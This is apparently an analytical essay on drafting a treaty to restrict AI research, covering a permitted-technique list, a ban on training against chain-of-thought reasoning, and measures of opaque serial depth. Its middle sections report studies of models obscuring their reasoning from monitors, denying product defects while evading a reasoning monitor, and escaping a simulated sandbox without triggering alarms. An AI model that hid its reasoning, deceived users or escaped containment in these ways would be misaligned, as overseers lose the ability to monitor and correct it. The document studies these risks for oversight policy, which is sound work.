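A division of the CTB classifies restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and share it with the division. Nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft contains no criteria for choosing between the two classes.

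The website treaty's *Article VIII* has a much broader first category. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that would raise a model's capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". It also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, whether or not the work is likely to lead to superintelligence. The two versions would treat the following projects differently:

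| Research project | Website treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| An optimiser that cuts training computation by 3 percent | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| An architecture that cuts training computation to a seventh | Restricted | Restricted |
| A training method that makes the finished model cheaper to run | Restricted | Probably not restricted unless it also makes the model much more capable |
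| A program that proves theorems from hand-written rules | Restricted, as a paradigm beyond machine learning | Restricted only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| A better way to train a model that only reads X-rays | Restricted if it also improves frontier methods | Permitted if it does not advance general abilities |

The website's wording is easier to apply, because a researcher who improves a frontier method knows that the work is restricted. But most machine learning researchers work on improving methods, so the ban would cover much of the field. The November wording allows more harmless work, but people could disagree about what counts as "significantly" and "dramatically".

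Someone would also have to judge the size of an improvement before the research is done. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict. He also cites evidence that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scales, so a small experiment could make a major advance look minor.

Small improvements also add up. If each of 36 successive ideas cuts training computation by 3 percent, together they cut it to 0.97³⁶, or about a third, of its original level. None of the ideas looks dramatic alone, but their combined effect equals a year of progress at the historical rate that the drafters cite as a reason for restricting research. The November wording could therefore permit much of the gradual progress that the agreement is supposed to stop.

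The drafters' notes on Article VIII suggest the broader reading. According to the notes, the ban would have to cover any research that could make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including advances in how finished models run. Article VIII lets the CTB modify the definition of restricted research, so the committee could adopt that reading.

The drafters have not settled where the boundary lies. In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. His 2026 paper on verification leaves open which research to restrict.

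### Who can change the rules

The agreement's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new Council decision, and either could veto a decision by the CTB. The Council could later admit other countries.

In an emergency, when waiting would pose a security risk, Article III lets the CTB's Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Even at the 60-fold yearly rate of progress that MIRI has suggested for developers who are catching up, a FLOP limit would become only about 1.4 times looser in that time.

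The website treaty has the same emergency powers but a Council of 15 members. If they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides, so six votes are enough when the minimum of ten members attend. In the November draft, either the United States or China can end an emergency measure by withholding its approval. The drafters argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also lets either government block tighter limits.

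The emergency clause does not mention the Whitelist. Article IV lets the CTB modify the Whitelist "in accordance with Article III", which seems to mean the ordinary procedure. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the CTB can update most definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto. But the draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a developer could not be sure when it could safely rely on a new entry. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by giving states 90 days to object to a recommended change.

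The omission does little harm when someone wants to add a technique, since waiting only delays a benefit. Removing one can be more urgent. Suppose a reinforcement learning algorithm on the Whitelist turns out to make models far more capable than anyone expected. The Director-General could not remove it immediately. Inspectors could still refuse new runs that use the algorithm, and the CTB could pause current ones if monitoring showed worrying results. The Director-General could also lower the FLOP limit, but that would stop runs that don't use the algorithm.

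It would be simple to let the Director-General remove a technique from the permitted list for thirty days. Emergency additions would be riskier, because a developer could train a model during those thirty days and keep it after the permission lapsed.

### An optimiser with one number changed

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP with a slightly altered optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's mistakes into changes to its weights. For each weight, training calculates a gradient, which measures how quickly the error grows as the weight increases. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight: m is the average of recent gradients, and v is the average of their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, it updates a weight w by the rule

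w ← w − η × m / vᵖ

where η sets the overall size of the steps and p is ½. The developer changes p to 0.4.

If a weight's gradient stays at a positive value g, then m = g and v = g², so the step is η × g^(1−2p). With p = ½, as in Adam, the exponent is zero and every weight moves equally far. With p = 0, the step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent with momentum, an older optimiser. If two weights have gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001, the first moves 100 times as far as the second with p = 0, 2.5 times as far with p = 0.4, and the same distance with p = ½. The altered rule therefore lies between the two optimisers and is much closer to Adam.

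Suppose the Whitelist names both optimisers. The run is above 10²² FLOP, so the developer submits its code, and the American and Chinese inspectors see the 0.4. The draft has no test for whether a variant is close enough to a listed technique, and it gives no range of permitted settings.

The developer can argue that it is still using Adam. Everyone who uses Adam has to choose a value for η, and a list that required a separate entry for each value would be useless. In the code, p is another number like η. An inspector can answer that changing η leaves the rule the same, whereas changing p produces a different rule. Engineers would probably agree with the inspector, but that is a convention about names, and the mathematics doesn't define a boundary between a new setting and a new technique.

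The provision for small modifications probably doesn't help the developer either. It covers changes to the procedure during training, and a separate paragraph of Article IV still limits the run to listed techniques. If the inspectors reject 0.4 at the start, the developer presumably can't switch to it halfway through.

Since both sides must approve, the stricter inspector decides. In this case the developer loses little, because it can set p back to ½ and start the run. A developer that had spent months designing a model around an unlisted architecture would lose much more.

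The developer could instead ask the CTB to add the variant to the Whitelist. To justify the request, it would want to show that 0.4 works better than ½. But strong evidence of improvement could also show that the developer had done restricted research, since any improvement would count under the website treaty's wording. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep quiet about the variants that most need review.

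A family entry would give a clearer answer. The CTB could list every optimiser that follows the formula above with p between 0 and ½, much as the sarin entry covers every molecule with a fixed core and up to ten carbons in one position. An inspector could then check one line of ordinary code, and an optimiser with p = 0.4 would pass.

However, the Whitelist allows every member of a listed family, including members that nobody has tried, so a family that is too broad would admit dangerous techniques. The chemical treaty's broad sarin family carried the opposite risk, that it would restrict some harmless chemicals. The CTB could probably test enough values of p to be confident about the whole range. It could not do the same for a family as open as "any attention mechanism", so entries for architectures would have to be much narrower.

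Combinations of permitted techniques raise a similar problem. If the Whitelist had ten options for each of six design choices, developers could combine them in a million ways, and the CTB could test very few of them. The draft does not specify whether approving the parts also approves every combination. The transformer largely combined already published ideas, including attention, and according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a seventh.

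### Why the drafters restrict research, and at what cost

The drafters accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. Steady improvements in algorithms would gradually defeat any fixed FLOP limit, and could eventually force governments to monitor home computers. A sudden advance on the scale of the transformer could do the same with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips, in which case controls on chips would no longer work.

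They also list the drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse the new powers to monitor researchers. In his 2026 paper, Scher adds that well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly. He estimates informally that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

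The drafters argue that the present course carries a greater danger of authoritarian rule than the agreement does. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. That is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't show that this agreement would be safe from abuse. They suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, though the Council starts with only two.

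Another objection is that countries outside the agreement would keep developing AI and overtake its members. MIRI answers that a coalition could deter and detect such projects if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. This answer is stronger for large training runs than for research, which may need only a few chips.

The publication ban could also fail in American courts. The drafters cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default until a commission released it. That law works much like a permitted list. But in 1979 the US government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A September 2025 report by MIRI examines this and other constitutional risks of classifying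 AI research.

Many critics doubt that governments would adopt the agreement. The drafters concede that the political will does not exist today and propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI also argues that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss.

Some safety researchers also object that the ban would slow down work on making AI safe. They want to study more capable models under careful control and use them as research assistants. The drafters think relying on AI to solve the safety problem is an irresponsible gamble, because early systems capable of the work may themselves be uncontrollable. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can be capable enough to help and still be safe to use.

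### The case for a permitted list

The main advantage of a permitted list is that drafters do not have to foresee dangerous inventions, as they would with a banned list. A permitted list written before the transformer was invented would have excluded it until somebody approved it, unless its entries allowed every new combination of old parts. A developer also gains little by inventing a substitute for a banned technique if the substitute is not on the permitted list either.

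Whether the list names permitted or banned techniques matters most when the governments that control it stop cooperating. The Wassenaar members did so in 2022, and a Council of two rivals easily could. A list of banned techniques would then leave every later invention legal, while the Whitelist would let developers go on using approved techniques but not add new ones to their monitored runs.

The list would also make secret research less useful. Scher points out that a covert laboratory might test ideas on a few hidden chips but would want a large data centre to train a powerful model using those ideas. If inspectors check the code in every large data centre, the laboratory cannot use a discovery there without exposing it. Inspectors would still miss a discovery that the laboratory used only on its hidden chips.

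### The case against

The same rule would keep out new safety methods. The training method of Anwar and colleagues, which makes a model's reasoning more informative, would have to be added to the list before anyone could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP. The exception for "safety evaluations" might not cover it, because the method trains a model rather than testing one. The draft also does not require a veto to be based on safety, so either government could block a harmless technique because it would benefit the other's companies.

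Trade secrets make even the first version of the list difficult to write. Companies already use many unpublished techniques, which they cannot use in monitored runs unless the CTB lists them. To list them, the CTB has to describe them in enough detail for American and Chinese inspectors to recognise them. The draft restricts the copying of data and code, but an inspector could still remember an algorithmic secret, which Scher notes is often a small piece of knowledge.

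Scher's 2026 paper describes a less restrictive check. Inspectors would review the code for "novel methods of relevance" and allow techniques that were either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A new way of filtering X-ray images could pass without being on the list of permitted techniques. But inspectors would have to judge relevance in each case, which brings back the uncertainty of the research ban.

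How much these drawbacks matter depends on the agreement's purpose. If its members want to halt progress in general-purpose AI, blocking new techniques is much of their aim, and the main drawback is that the list would also block new safety methods. If they only want to keep models' reasoning readable, a list of permitted techniques would forbid thousands of innovations that don't affect readability, and a narrow ban would be easier to justify.

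## The rule against training on visible reasoning, 2025 to 2026

The best-known candidate for a ban is rewarding or penalising a model's chain of thought. The ban is meant to keep the reasoning candid, so that overseers can keep using it to monitor the model. OpenAI already aims to follow such a rule voluntarily in reinforcement learning. Research since 2025 suggests that models can become harder to monitor even when a developer follows the rule, and that breaking it can make them easier to monitor.

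### What researchers asked for

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations, asked developers to protect monitorability. They gave two reasons why overseers can often learn something from a model's reasoning. The first, necessity, is that a long series of steps has to pass through the chain of thought. A transformer passes information upwards through its layers, and it can return a result to the lower layers only by writing it down as text and reading it back. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks that don't require it.

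Neither reason is a guarantee, because a model might write down only the harmless parts of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

The group asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and take them into account when deciding what to train and release, but it did not ask for a ban. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier copy of the model. The group also thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision, which scores the steps of the reasoning as well as the answer, made the model behave much better. Firm commitments to protect the chain of thought might rule out such methods, and nobody yet knew how much pressure on the reasoning was safe.

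Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, turned the request into four norms:

- Develop and publish tests of monitorability.
- "All else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".
- "All else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until researchers have other ways to get similar insight.
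- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The second norm asks developers, "where appropriate", to avoid training the chain of thought "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". Penalizing long reasoning to save money would seem to serve another purpose, but a developer could argue that a faster reply is a better output. The brief also acknowledges that process supervision may prove to be the right approach even if it reduces monitorability. These qualifications are sensible in advice to companies, but an inspector could not use them to decide whether a developer had complied.

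The Frontier Model Forum also declined to recommend that companies show chains of thought to the public, because public attention would pressure them to tidy up the text. An agreement that required publication could therefore encourage the training it bans.

### Rewarding only the answer

A developer who obeys the ban and scores only final answers still trains the reasoning. Suppose a model receives a prompt x, writes reasoning z and then gives an answer o. A scoring program sees only the answer and assigns it a reward r(o). Reinforcement learning moves the weights along the average of

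r(o) × [∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(o|x,z)]

The first term in the bracket makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely after that reasoning. The reward multiplies both, so a high score for the answer also reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it. Developers want this effect because models learn to reason well this way.

It can also remove information that an overseer would want. Suppose a model states its doubts in half of its chains of thought and leaves them out of the rest. The scoring program favors confident answers, accepting 80 percent of those that follow reasoning without doubts and 50 percent of the others. The developer then trains the model to reproduce the mix of accepted episodes. The share of reasoning without doubts rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent, after one round and to 91 percent after five, although the program had no access to the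 reasoning.

Experiments have produced evidence of a similar effect. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and others (2026) in which training on outputs alone led models to obscure their reasoning, including on tasks outside the training. They also reproduced an experiment by Haskins and others that involved no reward. The experimenters fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on invented documents, some of which described the monitoring of AI reasoning and its consequences. None of the documents contained an example of obscured reasoning. In a customer-service test, the model then denied product defects in 55.6 percent of the cases where there was one, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5 percent of those denials. The documents were written to produce concealment, so the result shows that the effect is possible but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training data causes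 it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers can also make reasoning more monitorable, even without a reward for monitorability. Moderately difficult tasks helped, while very hard ones made almost no difference. Allowing longer contexts in training sometimes reduced the gain even when the model performed better. A ban that ignores rewards for answers is therefore too narrow, but one that covers all such rewards would also prohibit some training that improves monitorability.

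### Training that improves the reasoning

The ban is also over-inclusive, because it would forbid the method of Anwar and colleagues for making reasoning more informative. In a group of answers to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning, the reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/L) × log(pᵢᵢ / p̄ᵢ)

where L is the length of the answer, pᵢᵢ is the probability of answer i after its own reasoning, and p̄ᵢ is the average probability of the same answer after each piece of reasoning in the group. Suppose there are four pairs, and an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, the ratio is about 2.9 and the reward is positive. If the answer has probability 0.8 after all four, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

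No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for.

The method repaired three kinds of damage. With it, the monitor caught 37.4 percent of the hidden cheating on programming tests. Longer reasoning explains little of that improvement, since the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating by a comparison model that was rewarded simply for writing more and reasoned at about the same length. In the customer-service test, the share of false denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent, and the denials became less than half as common. On hard science questions, the method recovered 56 percent of the monitorability that the length penalty had removed, a rise from 3.48 to about 3.66 on the 4-point scale, and the model kept 80 percent of the reduction in length.

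The method also helped some undamaged models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a reply would be unsafe rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, and the reasoning became shorter.

An exemption for this method would need careful wording. The full version limits how far the model's answers may change for a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving words a private meaning. In the programming experiment, the monitor falsely flagged 20.1 percent of honest solutions without that limit and 3.9 percent with it. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains survive later training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

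*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a more general criterion, which is whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. If the internal work that produces high-scoring reasoning also produces a better answer, the two rewards support each other and the reasoning stays useful. If they conflict, the reasoning is likely to become less useful, because the model can then score best by writing one thing and doing another. The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, planting a hidden flaw in code and tracking a series of coin flips. Classifying the pairs this way predicted the effect on monitorability.

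This is closer to the real danger than whether a score involved the reasoning. But these tasks are simple, and the researchers knew what each reward favoured. An inspector of a large training run with thousands of kinds of exercise would have to work that out for each one, and the developer could dispute the answer.

### Losing monitorability without breaking the ban

Training stages that the ban does not cover also affect monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, studied the influence of pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. It used two indirect measures, which were how well a model performs without writing out any reasoning and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain (controllability). A high score on either is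 a warning sign, because the model has less need to reveal its reasoning or more ability to edit it.

Better pre-training and some architectural changes improved models' performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

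The finding on pre-training is the most awkward for a drafter. The study measured its quality by perplexity, which is

exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the whole aim of pre-training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The evidence is a correlation, but if the link is causal, no list could remove this source of harm without restricting progress in pre-training itself.

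The controllability of models' reasoning was still low in early 2026. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed instructions about their reasoning in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. Models often continued to violate the instructions even after their reasoning included a statement that they were doing so.

In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with experts to describe how oversight might erode. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was reporting that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening in its tests of new models, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

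凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this without instructions.

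In another test, AISI researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result matters for the ban because it suggests that checking actions alone will not fully make up for unreadable reasoning.

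GPT-6 Astra comes close to a direct test of whether the ban keeps models' reasoning monitorable. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the model's release, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring Astra's chain of thought was much less effective than monitoring that of its earlier model, Sol. OpenAI attributed the change to Astra's greater general ability and ruled out direct pressure on the chain of thought and the new architecture as causes. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider the pre-training data, which may now contain many accounts of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. On either explanation, monitorability fell even though OpenAI followed the ban.

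The ban can still help preserve propensity, though it can do little about necessity, which declines as models manage harder problems without writing anything down. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that its model Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. A developer that penalised such a model for revealing its thoughts might make it suppress information habitually.

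### Accidents, tolerance and self-reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic have each broken their own version of the rule by accident. One of Anthropic's two faults exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes, and the other in under 0.01 percent. OpenAI's fault exposed it in 1.5 percent of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also affected several of OpenAI's smaller and faster models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5.

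OpenAI automatically scanned its past training for chains of thought among the inputs to scoring programs. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The outside reviewer at Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

These cases make it hard to base the ban on intent. Neither company meant to train on the reasoning, so a rule against doing so knowingly would have covered none of the episodes. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to check their scoring programs, since a developer that didn't check could not knowingly break it.

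A rule that ignores intent needs a tolerance, because some leaks are probably unavoidable in training systems with many separate scoring programs. Under a limit of 1 percent of episodes, the two larger faults would be violations and the smallest would not. But a percentage alone can mislead, as it did for mixtures of chemicals. If one developer exposes 8 percent of a million episodes and another exposes 1.5 percent of ten million, the second has the lower percentage but more exposed episodes, 150,000 against 80,000.

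Exposed reasoning does not always change the score. If it did so in one of every 100 exposed episodes at the first developer and one of every ten at the second, the totals would be 800 and 15,000 episodes. A better tolerance would limit both the share and the total number of episodes in which the reasoning changed the score. Developers could estimate both by rescoring a sample of transcripts with altered reasoning.

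Everything known about these faults comes from companies that chose to look for them and publish the results. Heavy penalties would give developers a reason to stop looking. An agreement could instead require the automatic scan, treat developers as compliant if they promptly report and repair the faults it finds, and penalise only those that skip the scan or hide its results. Voluntary disclosure is already incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much better monitors perform when they can see the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

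### Three wordings

A drafter could write the ban in at least three ways:

- **Narrow:** A developer shall not knowingly reward or penalise a model according to whether its chain of thought reveals misbehaviour.
- **Middle:** A developer shall not change a model's weights using any reward or penalty that depends on the chain of thought.
- **Broad:** A developer shall not train a model by any process in which the content of its chain of thought influences the weights.

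The table applies each wording to the cases above and to one more. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained one of its Qwen models. In the first stage, the developers filtered the worked examples to remove incomprehensible text, among other things.

| Case | Likely effect on monitorability | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
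| Deliberate penalty for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour | Lowers it | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Penalty for long reasoning | Lowers it somewhat | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Scoring program sees the reasoning by accident | Unclear | Allowed | Banned if the score depends on it | Banned |
| Reward for informative reasoning (Anwar and colleagues) | Raises it | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning that a reviewer likes | May lower it | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |
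| Removing incomprehensible examples | Probably raises it | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Reward for final answers only | Either | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Fine-tuning on documents about monitoring | Can lower it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Better pre-training | Lowers it, by indirect measures | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The narrow wording covers the most clearly harmful practice and almost nothing harmless, but violations are hard to prove. A developer could penalise "unprofessional" reasoning, get much the same result and deny that it was targeting reasoning about misbehaviour. The inspector would need internal messages or a witness to prove otherwise.

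Inspectors can check compliance with the middle wording by rescoring altered transcripts, which shows whether the reward depends on the reasoning. They don't need to know why the developer wrote the scoring program that way. But this wording bans the method of Anwar and colleagues, and developers can easily switch to fine-tuning on selected reasoning, which it doesn't cover because no reward is involved.

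The broad wording closes that gap but would also ban far too much harmless training. A reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning, so the wording would ban ordinary reinforcement learning for any model that thinks before it answers. It would still allow two of the training changes that can reduce monitorability, because neither involves the model's own chain of thought.

The middle wording is the best starting point, and three additions would improve it. The first would extend it to training examples chosen for what their reasoning reveals, while still letting developers discard unreadable text. The second would add the tolerance for accidents. The third would exempt a reward that the developer has shown in advance, on a smaller model, to increase monitorability.

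That exemption depends on a measure that developers and inspectors both accept. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate two things: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Anwar and colleagues combine the two ratings as

√(legibility × coverage)

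so perfectly clear reasoning that leaves out most of the steps, with ratings of 4 and 1, scores only 2. The measure is cheap enough for routine use. However, a clear and complete account that had little to do with how the model reached its answer could also score 4. A developer seeking the exemption should therefore also have to show that monitors catch more real misbehaviour after the training, on tests that the inspectors choose and the developer has not seen.

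## Defining architectures that reason without text, 2026

A developer can comply with a ban on rewarding or penalising the chain of thought and still build a model that can do most of its reasoning without writing it down. How much a model can reason this way depends partly on its architecture. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research worked out a way to measure this. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. It is the most precise attempt so far to define a worrying AI technique, and an inspector could calculate it before training starts.

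### Reasoning in hidden numbers

In a standard transformer, results from one run through the layers (a forward pass) can return to the first layer only as written tokens. Google's Gemma 3 models choose each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, or 2¹⁸, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The model's hidden state, the numbers inside it at that point, can hold far more. In a model with 8,192 numbers at each position (its width) and 16 bits per number, the hidden state takes up 131,072 bits.

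Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that stays in these hidden numbers (some researchers call it neuralese). Developers have several ways to build it:

- COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token. An overseer sees nothing until the model answers.
- A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. This is also called recurrent depth.
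- A full-bandwidth transformer passes a hidden state back alongside ordinary tokens. It can write a normal-looking chain of thought and also reason out of sight, so an inspector can't recognise it from its output.

Companies have a commercial reason to try such designs. According to Fortune (2026), recurrent depth can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt.

### Google DeepMind's definition

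Depth is the number of rounds a computation takes when steps that don't depend on each other run at the same time. For example, to add eight numbers with adders that each take two, four adders can sum four pairs at once, two more can add the results, and one can add the final two. This takes seven additions but only three rounds. A transformer does a vast amount of work in parallel, but a plan in which each step depends on the last needs successive rounds.

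In March 2026 Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, applied this idea to whole models. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, or gates, and define its depth as

depth = the minimum, over all circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

Because the definition uses a minimum, a developer cannot change the result by renaming layers or rearranging code. The definition also limits the size of the circuit, since otherwise a gigantic table of every possible question and answer would count as a shallow circuit for any model.

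The next step is to mark the readable points in the computation, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, it grows with the number of layers and only slowly with the length of the text. Latent reasoning multiplies it by the number of hidden steps. If a model can read, process and rewrite a permanent memory made of hidden numbers, the depth has no fixed bound.

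Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open which points count as readable. They suggested either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, or examining what training had optimised the point to do. Testing requires a finished model, so it would come too late for a rule that applies before training.

### What counts as readable

Redwood Research published a stricter definition in September 2026 and a longer version in November: Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, base theirs on how the developer trained the model. A point is readable if it meets three conditions:

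1. Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
2. The model has gained no new kinds of output there since. Virtually every token must have a meaning from pre-training or a specific meaning that people gave it, such as "end of text".
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through a token, from a later forward pass to an earlier one, because this could turn the token into a private signal between the passes.

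The third condition closes a loophole. Researchers have built networks that describe a model's hidden state in words and then reconstruct the state from the description. A developer could insert such a network between reasoning steps to turn each hidden state into text and back. The text would use ordinary words and might look like reasoning, but about 7,300 tokens can hold all 131,072 bits of the hidden state in the example above. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the model would work just like one with latent reasoning, and the developer could later remove the text and call this a performance optimisation. Under the third condition, these tokens do not count as readable because training optimised them to encode hidden states.

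This clause is harder to apply than the other two. An inspector has to read the training plan and judge whether the training would turn the tokens into a code for something else. Redwood Research acknowledges that this part of its definition is messy and that new architectures would need human judgement. It considered a purely formal alternative that would count any point as readable if only a few bits pass through it. However, that would allow "abstract chain of thought", in which a model reasons with invented tokens that have no human meaning.

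The definition is deliberately permissive about ordinary post-training. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it or the developer has penalised it for revealing misbehaviour. An agreement would therefore need both a depth limit and the ban on training against the chain of thought.

Redwood Research works through many designs, including these:

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Opaque serial depth |
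|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Text | One forward pass, however long the text |
| Model that can edit its earlier reasoning | Text | One forward pass |
| Mamba | A running internal summary, which could also be computed in parallel | Moderately higher |
| Looped transformer | Hidden state, between loops | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| COCONUT | Hidden state | Multiplied by the number of hidden steps |
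| Abstract chain of thought | Invented tokens | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Model that retrains itself while answering | Changes to its weights | Much higher, though Redwood sees room for debate |

### Working out the number

In Redwood's version, each gate can compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. A model has depth D or less if such a circuit can represent it with no opaque path longer than D. The circuit may round numbers differently from the model, but its behavior must not differ in any way that matters.

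For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

depth = L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the context (the text the model can take into account, in tokens), and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer has four sums whose length depends on the width and one that runs over the whole context. The 17 covers the shorter steps.

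Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Variations on this model give:

| Model | Depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers | 5,160 |
| 120 layers | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, looped four times | 20,640 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 |

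According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above about 17,000. The model with 1,000 latent steps is about 300 times deeper, so even a rough limit on depth would separate it from today's open models.

Looped models are a less clear case. A named entry that banned "looped transformers" would forbid the 60-layer model looped twice but allow the 120-layer model, although both have the same depth. A parameter entry that limited depth would treat them alike. If the depth limit were 17,000, a developer could loop the 60-layer model three times, which gives a depth of 15,480, but not four times.

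A depth limit would also go out of date slowly. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights in use. It combines this with the usual relation between model size and training computation, and estimates that depth grows as the eighth root of training computation. If that computation grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22. Over the 600 days that the disputed nerve agent amendment took, ordinary models would become about 1.4 times deeper. In that time, a FLOP limit would become outdated by a factor of about six, even at the lower estimate of algorithmic progress.

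### Three answers for one model

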